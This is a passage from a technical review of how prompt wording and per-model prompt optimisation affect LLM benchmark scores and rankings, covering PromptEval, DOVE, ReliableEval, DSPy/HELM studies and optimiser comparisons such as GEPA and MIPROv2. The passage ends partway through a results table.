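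The strict and lenient scores also depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries, because each one gives the model another chance to fail or succeed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models kept producing new answers to the same question as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. A high strict score is therefore harder to get with five wordings than with two.

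### Estimating the grid from a small sample

Any of these summaries could require thousands of runs per model. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced PromptEval, one of the last additions to PromptBench, which needs only a small part of the grid. It works as follows:

1. Choose which prompts to try on which items. The algorithm repeatedly takes a prompt with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items that the prompt hasn't yet met. This spreads the runs evenly.
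2. Run the model on those pairs and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a statistical model in which each prompt $p$ has a quality $\theta_p$ and each item $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$.
4. Use the fitted values to predict the missing results, and combine them with the observed ones to get a score for each prompt.
5. Sort the scores and read off the median, the top 5 per cent or whatever else is needed.

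The statistical model comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who answered different questions:

$$P(Y_{pi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_i)}}$$

A prompt of quality 1 has a 69 per cent chance of success on an item of difficulty 0.2 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2.

Suppose a test has 100 items and the evaluator has tried one prompt on four of them and got three correct answers. The raw score is 75 per cent, but four items are little evidence. If the fitted model predicts an average success rate of 62 per cent on the other 96, the estimate for the whole test is (3 + 96 × 0.62)/100, or about 62.5 per cent.

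Without this step, a small sample would make prompts look far more different than they are. If an evaluator spreads 200 runs over 100 prompts, each prompt gets two items and can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. PromptEval can also use the text of the prompts. Its most practical version converts each prompt into 25 numbers that represent its wording, so results for one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones.

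To test PromptEval, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates, producing about 21 million results. They then hid nearly all of the results and used the method to estimate the distribution of scores within each subject. Its estimates were accurate with about as many runs as two single-prompt evaluations. Two hundred runs were enough to estimate the median, on average less than 1 per cent of a subject's template-question pairs. PromptEval also beat simple averaging on LMentry and BIG-bench Hard.

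Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile to indicate what inexperienced users will get and the 95th to indicate what an expert prompt writer could achieve, but these estimates are less reliable than the median's and usually need more runs. Errors were also larger for MMLU subjects with many items, because the same number of runs covered a smaller share of the grid. The advantage over simple averaging shrank with 20 templates instead of 100.

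The statistical model also assumes that an item which is hard with one prompt is hard with all of them. Two items in the Brittlebench example don't fit this assumption. The model being tested gets the first right and the second wrong in two versions, and the reverse in the other two. PromptEval would give both items about a 50 per cent chance in every version. The estimated score for each version would still be correct, but an evaluator couldn't use the predictions to find out which items the model gets wrong with a particular prompt.

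On the full MMLU, scores averaged over all 57 subjects changed fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points. A single prompt may therefore be enough to identify a clear overall leader, but not to compare models on individual subjects such as law or chemistry.

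Maia Polo and colleagues also tried 100 prompts for an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, that compared four models of similar ability. The models' ranking changed with 36 per cent of the prompts.

### Ready-made variants

Researchers can also save money by sharing results. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 250 million model predictions that others can analyse without running the models themselves. It uses 100 items from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varies five parts of the prompt.

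| Part of the prompt | Versions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the options | 6 | capital letters, Roman numerals, Greek letters |
| Separator between options | 7 | new line, semicolon, "or" |
| Order of the options | 6 | original, alphabetical, correct answer first |
| Instruction | 13 | "Please answer the following question" |
| Worked examples | 2 | none, five |

Combining all of these gives 6,552 prompts for each item. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered them.

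One of the models, OLMoE, scored anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The order of the options could explain much of that range, because one setting puts the correct answer first in every item and another puts it last. A model that always picked the first option would score 100 per cent with one setting and zero with the other. A preference for the first option is a fault, but no sensible benchmark would put every correct answer in the same place, so the range exaggerates the variation an evaluator would see in practice.

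Wording alone had a smaller effect. With the other four parts averaged out, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between instructions. Adding five worked examples made scores steadier, but they still varied by more than 20 points on the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted.

DOVE also suggests how to search for a good prompt. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score was unreliable until the sample reached tens of millions of results. Choosing the best label style, the best separator and so on separately, then combining them, worked better with less data. Each label style appears in one in six prompts, so its average draws on far more results than any one prompt's score and is much less noisy.

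DOVE covers only multiple-choice questions. PromptSuite, a tool that some of the same researchers released in 2025, generates prompt variants for other tasks too. It divides a prompt into parts, such as the instruction and the worked examples, and changes each part separately. This saves evaluators from writing hundreds of prompts by hand, but they still have to decide which changes to allow.

### How many prompts are enough

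Producing DOVE took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service, even though none of its models was large. Few teams can afford to spend that on every new model.

Estimating only a model's average score across prompts takes far less computation. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item a randomly chosen prompt and scored the whole set. One pass takes as many model calls as an ordinary single-prompt test and gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all the prompts. They repeated it 20 times to make the estimate more precise. The method can't identify a model's best or worst prompt, because each prompt is tested on only a few items.

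In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts an evaluation needs. They run a reference model with 100 prompts, draw smaller random subsets, and look for the smallest size that reliably gives nearly the same result as all 100. They suggest allowing an error of at most one percentage point, with at least 90 per cent confidence. An evaluator who can't run that many prompts can use fewer and report a larger margin of error.

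They applied this to five leading models of early 2025. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points across prompts. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3 and Llama-3.3-70B, it was at most about 1.4 points. By the usual formula for the error of an average, the suggested standard would require about 84 prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and at most 6 for each of the others.

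This is a problem for the method because its reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, was one of the steady models. The number of prompts that is enough for Llama could be much too small for DeepSeek-V3. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that the number depends on the model as well as the dataset. A cautious evaluator would check the spread of scores for every model and add prompts where it is large.

They also criticise PromptEval for assuming that every answer is either right or wrong, which doesn't suit tasks such as summarising. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using a cut-off to convert graded scores to right or wrong, and did so in their experiment with the judge. ReliableEval works with any kind of score, but it doesn't fill in missing results, so each prompt needs its own run.

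### Which prompts belong in the set

All of these methods start from a given set of prompts. That set can't be sampled from a list of all the reasonable ways to phrase a request, because no such list exists. Lior and colleagues treat every prompt with the same meaning as equally likely, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't describe how people write. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing the set of prompts rather than choosing a single prompt.

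The choice can decide which model scores higher. With equal weights, model B leads model A by one point in the opening example. If the evaluator drops prompt 3 because nobody would write it, A leads by 72 to 69. If the evaluator keeps prompt 3 but weights each prompt by the share of users who would write it, with 40 per cent each for prompts 1 and 2 and 20 per cent for prompt 3, A leads by 0.6 points.

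An average can therefore penalise a model for failing on prompts that have little to do with its use. In *State of What Art?*, LLaMA-based models did about as well on LMentry as T5-based models when each was judged by its best prompts. The LLaMA-based models had lower averages because they scored close to zero on many paraphrases. A developer would notice such a failure at once and change the prompt. In 29 of 40 comparisons, the four OpenAI models also scored higher with LMentry's original instructions than their estimated average over the paraphrases. The paraphrases may have been worse instructions, or the models may have seen the originals in training.

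It is also hard to tell whether generated paraphrases mean the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote four alternatives to each judge prompt in a set. An automatic measure gave pairs of prompts an average similarity of 0.93, where 0.80 commonly counts as high. Human annotators, asked whether two prompts required the same evaluation, gave an average of 76 out of 100. That is a good score, but some of the variation may still come from differences in meaning.

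*Say It Another Way* (2025) controls the changes more tightly. It tells a language model to make one specified kind of edit, such as changing the prepositions, and leave the other words alone. This makes it clearer what caused a change in the score. To estimate how a model will perform for real users, though, an evaluator also needs to know how often people write each version.

Evaluators also have to decide which prompts to leave out. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models with five versions of each prompt but used only four to calculate the spread in accuracy. The fifth version changed the format, and its results on ARC Challenge reflected a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring code. Leaving it out was reasonable, but another team might have kept it and reported a much larger spread.

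A check by Mizrahi and colleagues partly answers these doubts. They ranked the models before and after removing the faulty paraphrases, and the two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark and the measure. (They left out one LMentry task whose scoring script appeared to contain an error.) A large set can evidently include some bad prompts without changing the ranking much. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the faulty and the sound prompts, so this doesn't show that a set from another source would rank the models the same way. Comparing two sets written independently for the same tasks would be a better test.

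A more general reply comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for judging how far a score would hold under other conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that the relevant conditions are those the researcher considers equally acceptable. On this view, the evaluator has to state which prompts would have served equally well, not discover a natural population of prompts, and the result applies to the stated set. Repeating a test with one prompt also shows only how stable the model is with that prompt.

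This is a sound answer for a single study, but it doesn't make different studies comparable. Two careful teams can accept different prompts and get different averages without either being wrong, so each needs to publish its full set of prompts. If a product is already in use, the evaluator can draw prompts from its logs, which are closer to a real population, and weight them by how often people write them.

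Messing points out that averaging over more wordings reduces the uncertainty due to wording but not the effect of the scoring method. If the answer extractor misses correct replies, using 100 prompts will give a precise average of the wrong scores. Messing recommends separately reporting how much the result changes under another scoring method.

Some new benchmarks still use only one wording of each prompt. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values that models express, cites the finding that ten of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks had a $W$ below 0.55, but it does not test rewordings of its own prompts. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals account only for the choice of test items. The paper states this limitation, which at least warns readers that a differently worded prompt could move a score outside its interval.

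## Optimising the prompt for each model before comparing models

People building a product need only one good prompt for the model they choose. Some researchers therefore look for a good prompt for each model, usually with an automatic prompt optimiser, before comparing the models.

### Same prompt or equal effort

A shared prompt may happen to suit one model, as prompt 2 suits model A in the opening example. If the aim is to find the best model for a task, it seems fairer to put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each model, as developers do in practice. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, call this approach application-centric. Model-centric evaluation instead uses the same prompt for every model.

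Let $p_0$ be the shared prompt and $F$ the optimiser. For each model $m$, the optimiser uses training and validation items to search for a better prompt $p_m^{*}$, and the evaluator then scores the model with that prompt:

$$p_m^{*}=F(p_0,\,m,\,D_{\text{train}},\,D_{\text{val}}),\qquad \text{score}(m)=S(m,\,p_m^{*})$$

The main objection is that the score now depends on $F$ as well as on the model. Using a different optimiser, or running the same one again, might change how the models rank. The search also costs extra, and other researchers may be unable to repeat it if it relies on a commercial model to write the candidate prompts.

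Equal effort is also hard to define. Researchers often count rollouts, each of which is one run of the model on one item. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) uses such a count to align the budgets of several optimisers. But rollouts cost much more on some models than on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) paid $0.07 per 1,000 calls to GPT-4o Mini and $1.92 per 1,000 to GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes much longer replies. At those rates, giving both models the same number of calls means spending about 27 times as much on Luna, while spending the same amount on both gives GPT-4o Mini about 27 times as many calls.

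A leaderboard can be fair if every contributor tunes their prompts or if nobody does, but not if only some do. MTEB ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification, and lets contributors set the prompts for their own models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 prompts per task on six of these models. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

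### The DSPy and HELM study

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues at Stanford (2025) combined HELM with DSPy, a framework that builds prompts from standard parts and can optimise them. They tested six models on seven benchmarks. Three were general (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four were medical: MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes), Medec (errors in clinical text), and HeadQA and MedBullets (exam questions).

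Each model took every benchmark with five prompting methods:

- The HELM baseline gives a plain instruction, with no worked examples and no chain of thought.
- Zero-Shot Predict puts the same instruction into DSPy's format.
- Zero-shot chain of thought also asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- BFRS tries random sets of up to three worked examples and keeps the best set.
- MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instruction and examples.

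The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 57.2 | 47.8 | 60.5 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 49.3 | 61.4 |
| Chain of thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 66.2 |
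| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 66.2 |

DSPy's format raised the average score by less than a point, and chain of thought raised it by almost five more. The two optimisers averaged 66.3, almost no improvement on chain of thought. They also added more than 1,700 tokens to the prompt, compared with 164 for chain of thought. Aali and colleagues therefore call chain of thought the best value, although their cost figures leave out the tokens the model generates when reasoning.

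A controlled test on MedCalc-Bench also suggests that reasoning is the main cause. When Aali and colleagues added chain of thought without changing the instructions or examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 19.9 to 26.8 per cent and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7 to 21.7 per cent.

With each model's best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the leader changed on two. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 per cent at baseline but trailed by 78.4 to 80.6 with the best prompts. Claude also overtook o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench, where it had trailed by 13 points at baseline.

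### How much of the change came from optimisation

Both changes of leader also occurred when the models shared a chain-of-thought prompt. With that prompt, Claude led o3 Mini by 79.7 to 76.2 on MMLU-Pro and by 35.3 to 34.2 on MedCalc-Bench. Switching from it to each model's best prompt changed the order on only three benchmarks and never changed the leader. The study is therefore better evidence against one particular shared prompt than for optimising the prompt separately for each model.

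The baseline put most of the models at a disadvantage. Of the six, only O3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. It gained only 2.3 points from its best prompt, compared with 4.8 to 12.6 for the others. Letting every model reason narrowed O3 Mini's average lead over Claude from about 6 points to 3.

Even models without a reasoning mode may reason without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering did nothing to prevent this. They measured the gain from chain of thought against two baselines. One asked for only the final answer, and the other started the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. On competition mathematics,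 Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off gained 2.7 points against the first baseline and 16.0 against the second. Across the 29 open models in the main experiment, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five.

Something similar probably happened in the DSPy study. Qwen3 4B scored 80.2 per cent on GSM8K at baseline, which would be surprisingly high for such a small model if it did not write out its working.

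Another weakness is that Aali and colleagues apparently chose the "best prompt" for each model and benchmark by taking the highest of the five test scores, which tends to favour lucky results. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini scored highest with the plain instruction in DSPy's format, and prompts from both optimisers scored lower than the HELM baseline.

Each result also comes from a single run. On MMLU-Pro, O3 Mini's baseline lead is 8 questions in 1,000, and Claude's later lead is 22. The confidence intervals, roughly 3 points either way, overlap in both comparisons. When Aali and colleagues pooled all the models and benchmarks, chain of thought and both optimisers beat the baseline significantly, but that doesn't show which model is better on MMLU-Pro.

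The published sizes of the data splits also cast doubt on the paper's statement that the optimisers never saw the test items. MedBullets had 246 training and 62 validation items, which add up to 308, the same size as its test set. For GPQA, the training and validation sets add up to 448 items, the size of the whole main dataset, yet the study also had 446 test items. If the sets overlapped, the effect was probably small, because each prompt contained at most three examples and the optimisers didn't consistently beat chain of thought on either benchmark.

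MMLU-Pro had only 35 training and 35 validation items, while DSPy's guidance for MIPROv2 is to use at least 200 examples. With MIPROv2, Llama 3.3 scored 56.5 per cent, 8 points below its baseline. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on this benchmark, an optimiser that rewrites prompts after reviewing their failures.

| MMLU-Pro accuracy, per cent | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.3 | 69.5 |
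| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.6 | 55.1 |

Gemini beats GPT-4o when prompts are optimised with MIPROv2 but loses to it with GEPA. Qwen3 4B beats Llama by 12 points or trails it by 8, depending on the optimiser. Critics of the equal-effort approach would expect these reversals, though a larger training set might have reduced them.

Aali and colleagues study this problem, but one of their own comparisons is uneven. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, optimising the prompt with MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4 to 78.8 per cent. They compare this with leaderboard scores for larger models, such as 81.7 per cent for GPT-4o, without having optimised the prompts for those models.

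### Larger changes on business tasks

Sadjoli and colleagues, from Stanford and the software company SAP, found larger changes in ranking. They tested five models from 2024, three closed and two open, and withheld the models' names for confidentiality. Three of the eight datasets were public: GSM8K, OpenbookQA and five MMLU subjects. The other five came from business uses, such as routing requests to a digital assistant, advising customers and extracting data from delivery notes.

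TextGrad, an optimiser that revises the instruction in response to written criticism, ran on all eight datasets. MIPRO, which also chooses worked examples, ran on the public ones. Both used GPT-4o as the critic model, which helps improve the prompts.

Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimisation averaged 0.23 for TextGrad and 0.36 for MIPRO. With five models, a tau of 0.23 means that about four of the ten pairs of models changed order. The ranking hardly changed for request routing (0.95) but partly reversed for customer advice (−0.40), where Model C fell from first to last and Model E rose from fourth to first.

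Some of these rankings were unreliable even before optimisation. On GSM8K, the five models initially scored between 80.7 and 85.0 per cent on 300 test items, and each score had a standard error of about 2 points, so a different sample of items could have reordered the models.

Many of the gains came from fixing the format of replies. In one GSM8K problem, Model D correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees left, but its last sentence ended with "after 10 years". The scoring code took the last number, so it recorded 10. The optimised prompt included an instruction to highlight the answer at the end, which allowed the code to find it. Better answer extraction would have fixed this too. On the delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6 to 73.1 per cent, and the published example shows that it had been returning empty values. That gain matters more in practice because a business program needs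 those values.

Optimisation sometimes made results worse. MIPRO gave Model E an MMLU prompt that didn't make clear which questions were examples. The model answered every question in order, and the scoring code took its first answer as the reply to the test question. Sadjoli and colleagues suggest that the critic had relied on the model to recognise the examples, and they recommend checking that the critic and the optimiser suit the model.

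Two of the datasets have problems. The dataset for turning requests into database queries had only 56 items, all of them used for testing. The 54 training and validation items must therefore have come from the same set, so gains there may not carry over to new requests. For MMLU, three of the four columns in the published results are identical to those for GSM8K. The error is probably only in the table, because the reported rank correlations for the two datasets differ, which identical scores couldn't produce. It still prevents readers from checking the MMLU results.

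Sadjoli and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two optimisers and one critic, didn't repeat the searches and didn't test reasoning models. They also withhold the model names, which makes the work difficult to reproduce. They still recommend optimisation as a standard step when choosing a model for an application.

### Whether newer models still benefit

Models that already reason seem to gain little from standard prompting techniques. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared direct prompting with seven techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. For eight model configurations run without reasoning, five techniques raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. For four open models with reasoning switched on, six techniques stayed within 0.51 points of direct prompting and the other lowered accuracy by almost 3. However, these techniques were fixed templates, and an optimiser might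 find better prompts.

Lesort and colleagues tested that possibility with six optimisers on chess puzzles. They ran each search three times, and the study cost about $800. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3 to 33.9 per cent and overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, which had started near 32 and didn't gain significantly. Those two wrote by far the longest replies, which fits the pattern of reasoning models gaining least. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote only about 12 tokens per call and didn't gain significantly either.

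The best optimiser also varied by model, so using the same optimiser for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Several optimisers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help write prompts, and it may have been better at writing them for the closely related Flash Lite than for the other models.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain for qwen3.8-flash with any of four kinds of optimiser. Many of their tests had only 20 items, but the result was the same on 190 GPQA questions. On a financial-analysis task, GEPA raised gpt-6's score from 0.70 to 0.89 but barely changed qwen3.8-flash's, so optimising with GEPA considerably widened gpt-6's small lead. (The paper gives gpt-6's gain as 0.14, which doesn't match those scores.) Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to rules that GEPA derived from the scoring feedback, such as which style of summary earned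 points, and that part reflects knowledge of the test rather than better analysis.

Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) includes prompt optimisation tests with GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. None produced a statistically confirmed gain, but the tests used 40 and 49 items, so they could detect only a large one. In *PromptFlow* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved more than the non-reasoning Qwen-Max on classification and on finding names in text. Reasoning models may still benefit when a task depends on special rules or formats that the starting prompt doesn't explain.

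### What to fix and publish

A shared prompt is cheaper and easier to repeat for a public leaderboard. Optimising each model's prompt with equal effort is a better test when choosing a model for one product, but it needn't come first. An evaluator can start with a shared prompt that lets every model reason, and with scoring code that accepts any correct answer the product could use. Those two changes account for much of the gain in the older studies. If the leading models' scores are still close, the evaluator can then optimise the prompt for each of them.

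Before the search begins, the evaluator should fix:

- the starting prompt, the reasoning setting and the limit on reply length
- the optimiser, its settings and the model that writes the candidate prompts
- the budget for each model, in both rollouts and money
- separate training, validation and test items
- the number of searches per model and a rule for choosing the final prompt from validation scores alone

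The published results should show each model's score with the shared prompt beside its optimised score, so readers can see how much the search contributed. They should also include the final prompts, the individual replies and the results of every search, including failed ones. Aali and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage leaderboard gaming unless evaluators standardise the types of prompt, report search budgets or summarise results over several prompts.

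The evaluator should also record which model produced each response. Yang and Li found that commercial gateways silently sent requests to substitute models during outages, and they excluded the results they couldn't verify.

Finally, trying each model's optimised prompt on the others, using validation items, is worthwhile. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), such transfers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent, so one model's optimised prompt is a poor standard for all. But a borrowed prompt sometimes works better than one optimised for the model itself. In the chess study, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6 per cent with a prompt optimised for a much weaker model, Jev 1.13, compared with an average of 16.3 per cent from the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself.

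## Setting up a fair comparison of prompt methods

Evaluators can use an optimiser to compare models, or they can test the optimiser itself. PromptBench compared hand-written methods such as chain of thought, while many newer studies compare optimisers. One optimiser may beat another because it searches better, or because the evaluator gave it a better starting prompt, more rollouts or a stronger model to write its prompts.

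### Searching under a budget

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the optimiser's task as maximising the expected score within a fixed number of rollouts. For one prompt $p$ and a model $f$ whose weights don't change, with $\mu$ scoring each reply from 0 to 1:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(f([p,x]),\,y\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \#\text{rollouts}\le B$$

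The optimiser has no access to $\mathcal{T}$, the whole population of questions for the task. It uses training items to work out what to change and validation items to compare candidate prompts. The evaluator then uses a held-out test set to estimate the winning prompt's expected score. Testing one prompt on 300 validation items takes 300 rollouts, so a budget of 3,000 rollouts allows only ten full tests. In systems that call a model several times, $p$ stands for the whole set of prompts.

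Four well-known optimisers need different things from the evaluator:

- OPRO shows a language model the task description, some examples and the prompts tried so far with their scores, and asks for a better instruction. It needs only scores to guide it.
- TextGrad has a language model write criticism of failed replies and uses it to revise the prompt. It needs written feedback.
- MIPROv2 prepares a stock of instructions and a stock of worked examples, which come from training items the model has answered correctly. A statistical model predicts which combinations will score well, and each new result improves the predictions. It needs scores and some items that the model can already solve.
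- GEPA rewrites instructions using written feedback on individual replies, and keeps a pool of prompts that do well on different items. It needs written feedback and a score for each item.

In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on three training items. The scoring code returns a score for each reply and a comment, which may list the documents the system failed to find. A language model reads the prompt, the replies and the comments, then writes a new version of the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three items, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on all the validation items. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

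GEPA sometimes works on a prompt other than the best one so far. Suppose prompt A gets validation items 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 3 and 4, and C gets only 1. GEPA drops C because A solves everything that C does and more. It keeps B because only B solves item 4. It picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, in proportion to how many items each has the top score on. Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with the rule, but by only 6.1 points when it always worked on the best prompt.

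### GEPA's lead over MIPROv2

In the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats MIPROv2 "by over 10 percentage points". They used six benchmarks:

- HotpotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia articles.
- HoVer tests whether a system can find the documents needed to check a claim.
- IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output.
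- PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing personal information.
- AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain mathematics problems.

The average lead over the six was smaller than 10 points.

| Average score, per cent | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 7.0 |

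GEPA led MIPROv2 by more than 10 points only on individual tasks: HotpotQA and PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini, and PUPA and AIME with Qwen3 8B. The largest lead was 12 points, on AIME. Most of that gap arose because MIPROv2 lowered Qwen's score from 27.3 to 20.0 per cent. GEPA raised the score to 32.0.

Agrawal and colleagues matched the search budgets by stopping GEPA at about the number of rollouts MIPROv2 had used on each benchmark. GEPA's totals ranged from 1,839 to 7,051, and they report that the two budgets never differed by more than 10.15 per cent. But they also report that MIPROv2 used at least 2,270 rollouts on every benchmark, while GEPA used 1,839 on the two mathematics sets, which is a larger gap than 10.15 per cent. If both figures are right, MIPROv2 had the larger budget on those sets, so the mismatch can't explain GEPA's lead.

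GEPA and MIPROv2 used nearly the same number of rollouts, but GEPA got more information from each one. On HotpotQA, its feedback listed the relevant documents the system still had to find, and on IFBench it listed the instructions the reply had broken. MIPROv2 received only a score. Using such comments well is a strength of GEPA, but evaluators shouldn't expect the same lead on tasks marked only right or wrong. TextGrad had the same budget and similar feedback, but without comments on a system's individual steps, and averaged 59.1 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini.

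### The starting prompt

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found that GEPA could fail badly when its starting prompt was faulty. GEPA's official starting prompt for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, required a reply with the final answer first and the working second. Because a language model writes its reply in order, it had to give the answer before working it out. Accuracy was 23.81 per cent with this prompt and fell to 13.50 per cent after GEPA optimised it. A well-formed starting prompt gives about 85 per cent.

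The model that rewrote the prompt repeatedly attributed the errors to poor reasoning. It added instructions to work step by step and check each calculation, but never swapped the two fields. Liu and colleagues saw the same failure with two prompt-writing models.

The fall in accuracy is surprising. GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool and returns the prompt with the best validation average, so the new prompt should have done at least as well as the old one on the validation items. If GEPA ran as described, scores on those items predicted test accuracy poorly.

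Liu and colleagues' alternative optimiser, VISTA, reached 87.57 per cent from the same starting prompt. However, they had given it a list of common kinds of failure with suggested fixes, and it could also restart from a blank prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show how GEPA would have done with the same list.

GEPA did much better in *ESPO* (2026), which started every method from the same deliberately weak prompt on seven datasets.

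| Method | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 31.1 |
| Adding worked examples | 29.7 |
| GEPA | 70.9 |
| ESPO | 74.7 |

The two results may differ because the prompts had different faults. In the ESPO test, the instruction was misleading, and a language model can often work out a better one by reading failed replies. In the GSM8K prompt, the output fields were in the wrong order. The ESPO comparison also favours methods that rewrite instructions, because methods that only add examples are not designed to fix a bad instruction and have to leave it in place.

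The starting point can also differ between methods in the same study. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) compared three optimisers from its own software library with two from other frameworks. All five received the same task description, but only the library's own three also received a set of prompts that the library had generated from it. GEPA, one of the two outside optimisers, scored 42.0 per cent on SST-5, a five-grade sentiment classification task, below the 44.6 per cent average of three unoptimised prompts. This may be because GEPA searched badly or because it started from something worse than those three prompts.

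Gains also tend to look smaller when the starting prompt is good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. The two accuracy measures started at 91.0 and 87.6 per cent and rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points. A fair test would run each method from both a plain prompt and a good hand-written one, and report each starting prompt's score beside the final result.

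### A simple search as the baseline

An optimiser should also beat a simpler way of spending the same budget. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested several optimisers against a search with only four steps:

1. Draw a few training items at random.
2. Show them to a language model and ask it to write a prompt for the task.
3. Score the prompt on a fixed set of validation items.
4. Keep it if it beats the best prompt so far, then start again.

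The search generates prompts and keeps the best, without examining failures or revising earlier prompts, so it shows how much an evaluator can gain from generation and selection alone.

Chen's most controlled test used StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. Chen switched off the training and left the rest of the method unchanged. On two groups of classification tasks, average scores with and without training differed by only 0.4 points. Training raised scores by 1.8 points on MMLU, 2.3 on tasks with more open-ended answers, and 4.4 on tasks that require the model to infer an instruction from examples. That last gain disappeared when the version without reinforcement learning ran for 100 rounds of the training data instead of 30.

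On the classification tasks, a run cost $1.35 to $1.93 without training and $4.76 to $5.96 with it. The runs without training cost less only because they used a cheaper GPU, since they took slightly longer.

Chen then compared the simple search with GEPA and MIPROv2 on the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, in per cent, with the number of rollouts for GEPA and the simple search. MIPROv2 had the same budget as GEPA.

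| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search | Rollouts, GEPA | Rollouts, simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
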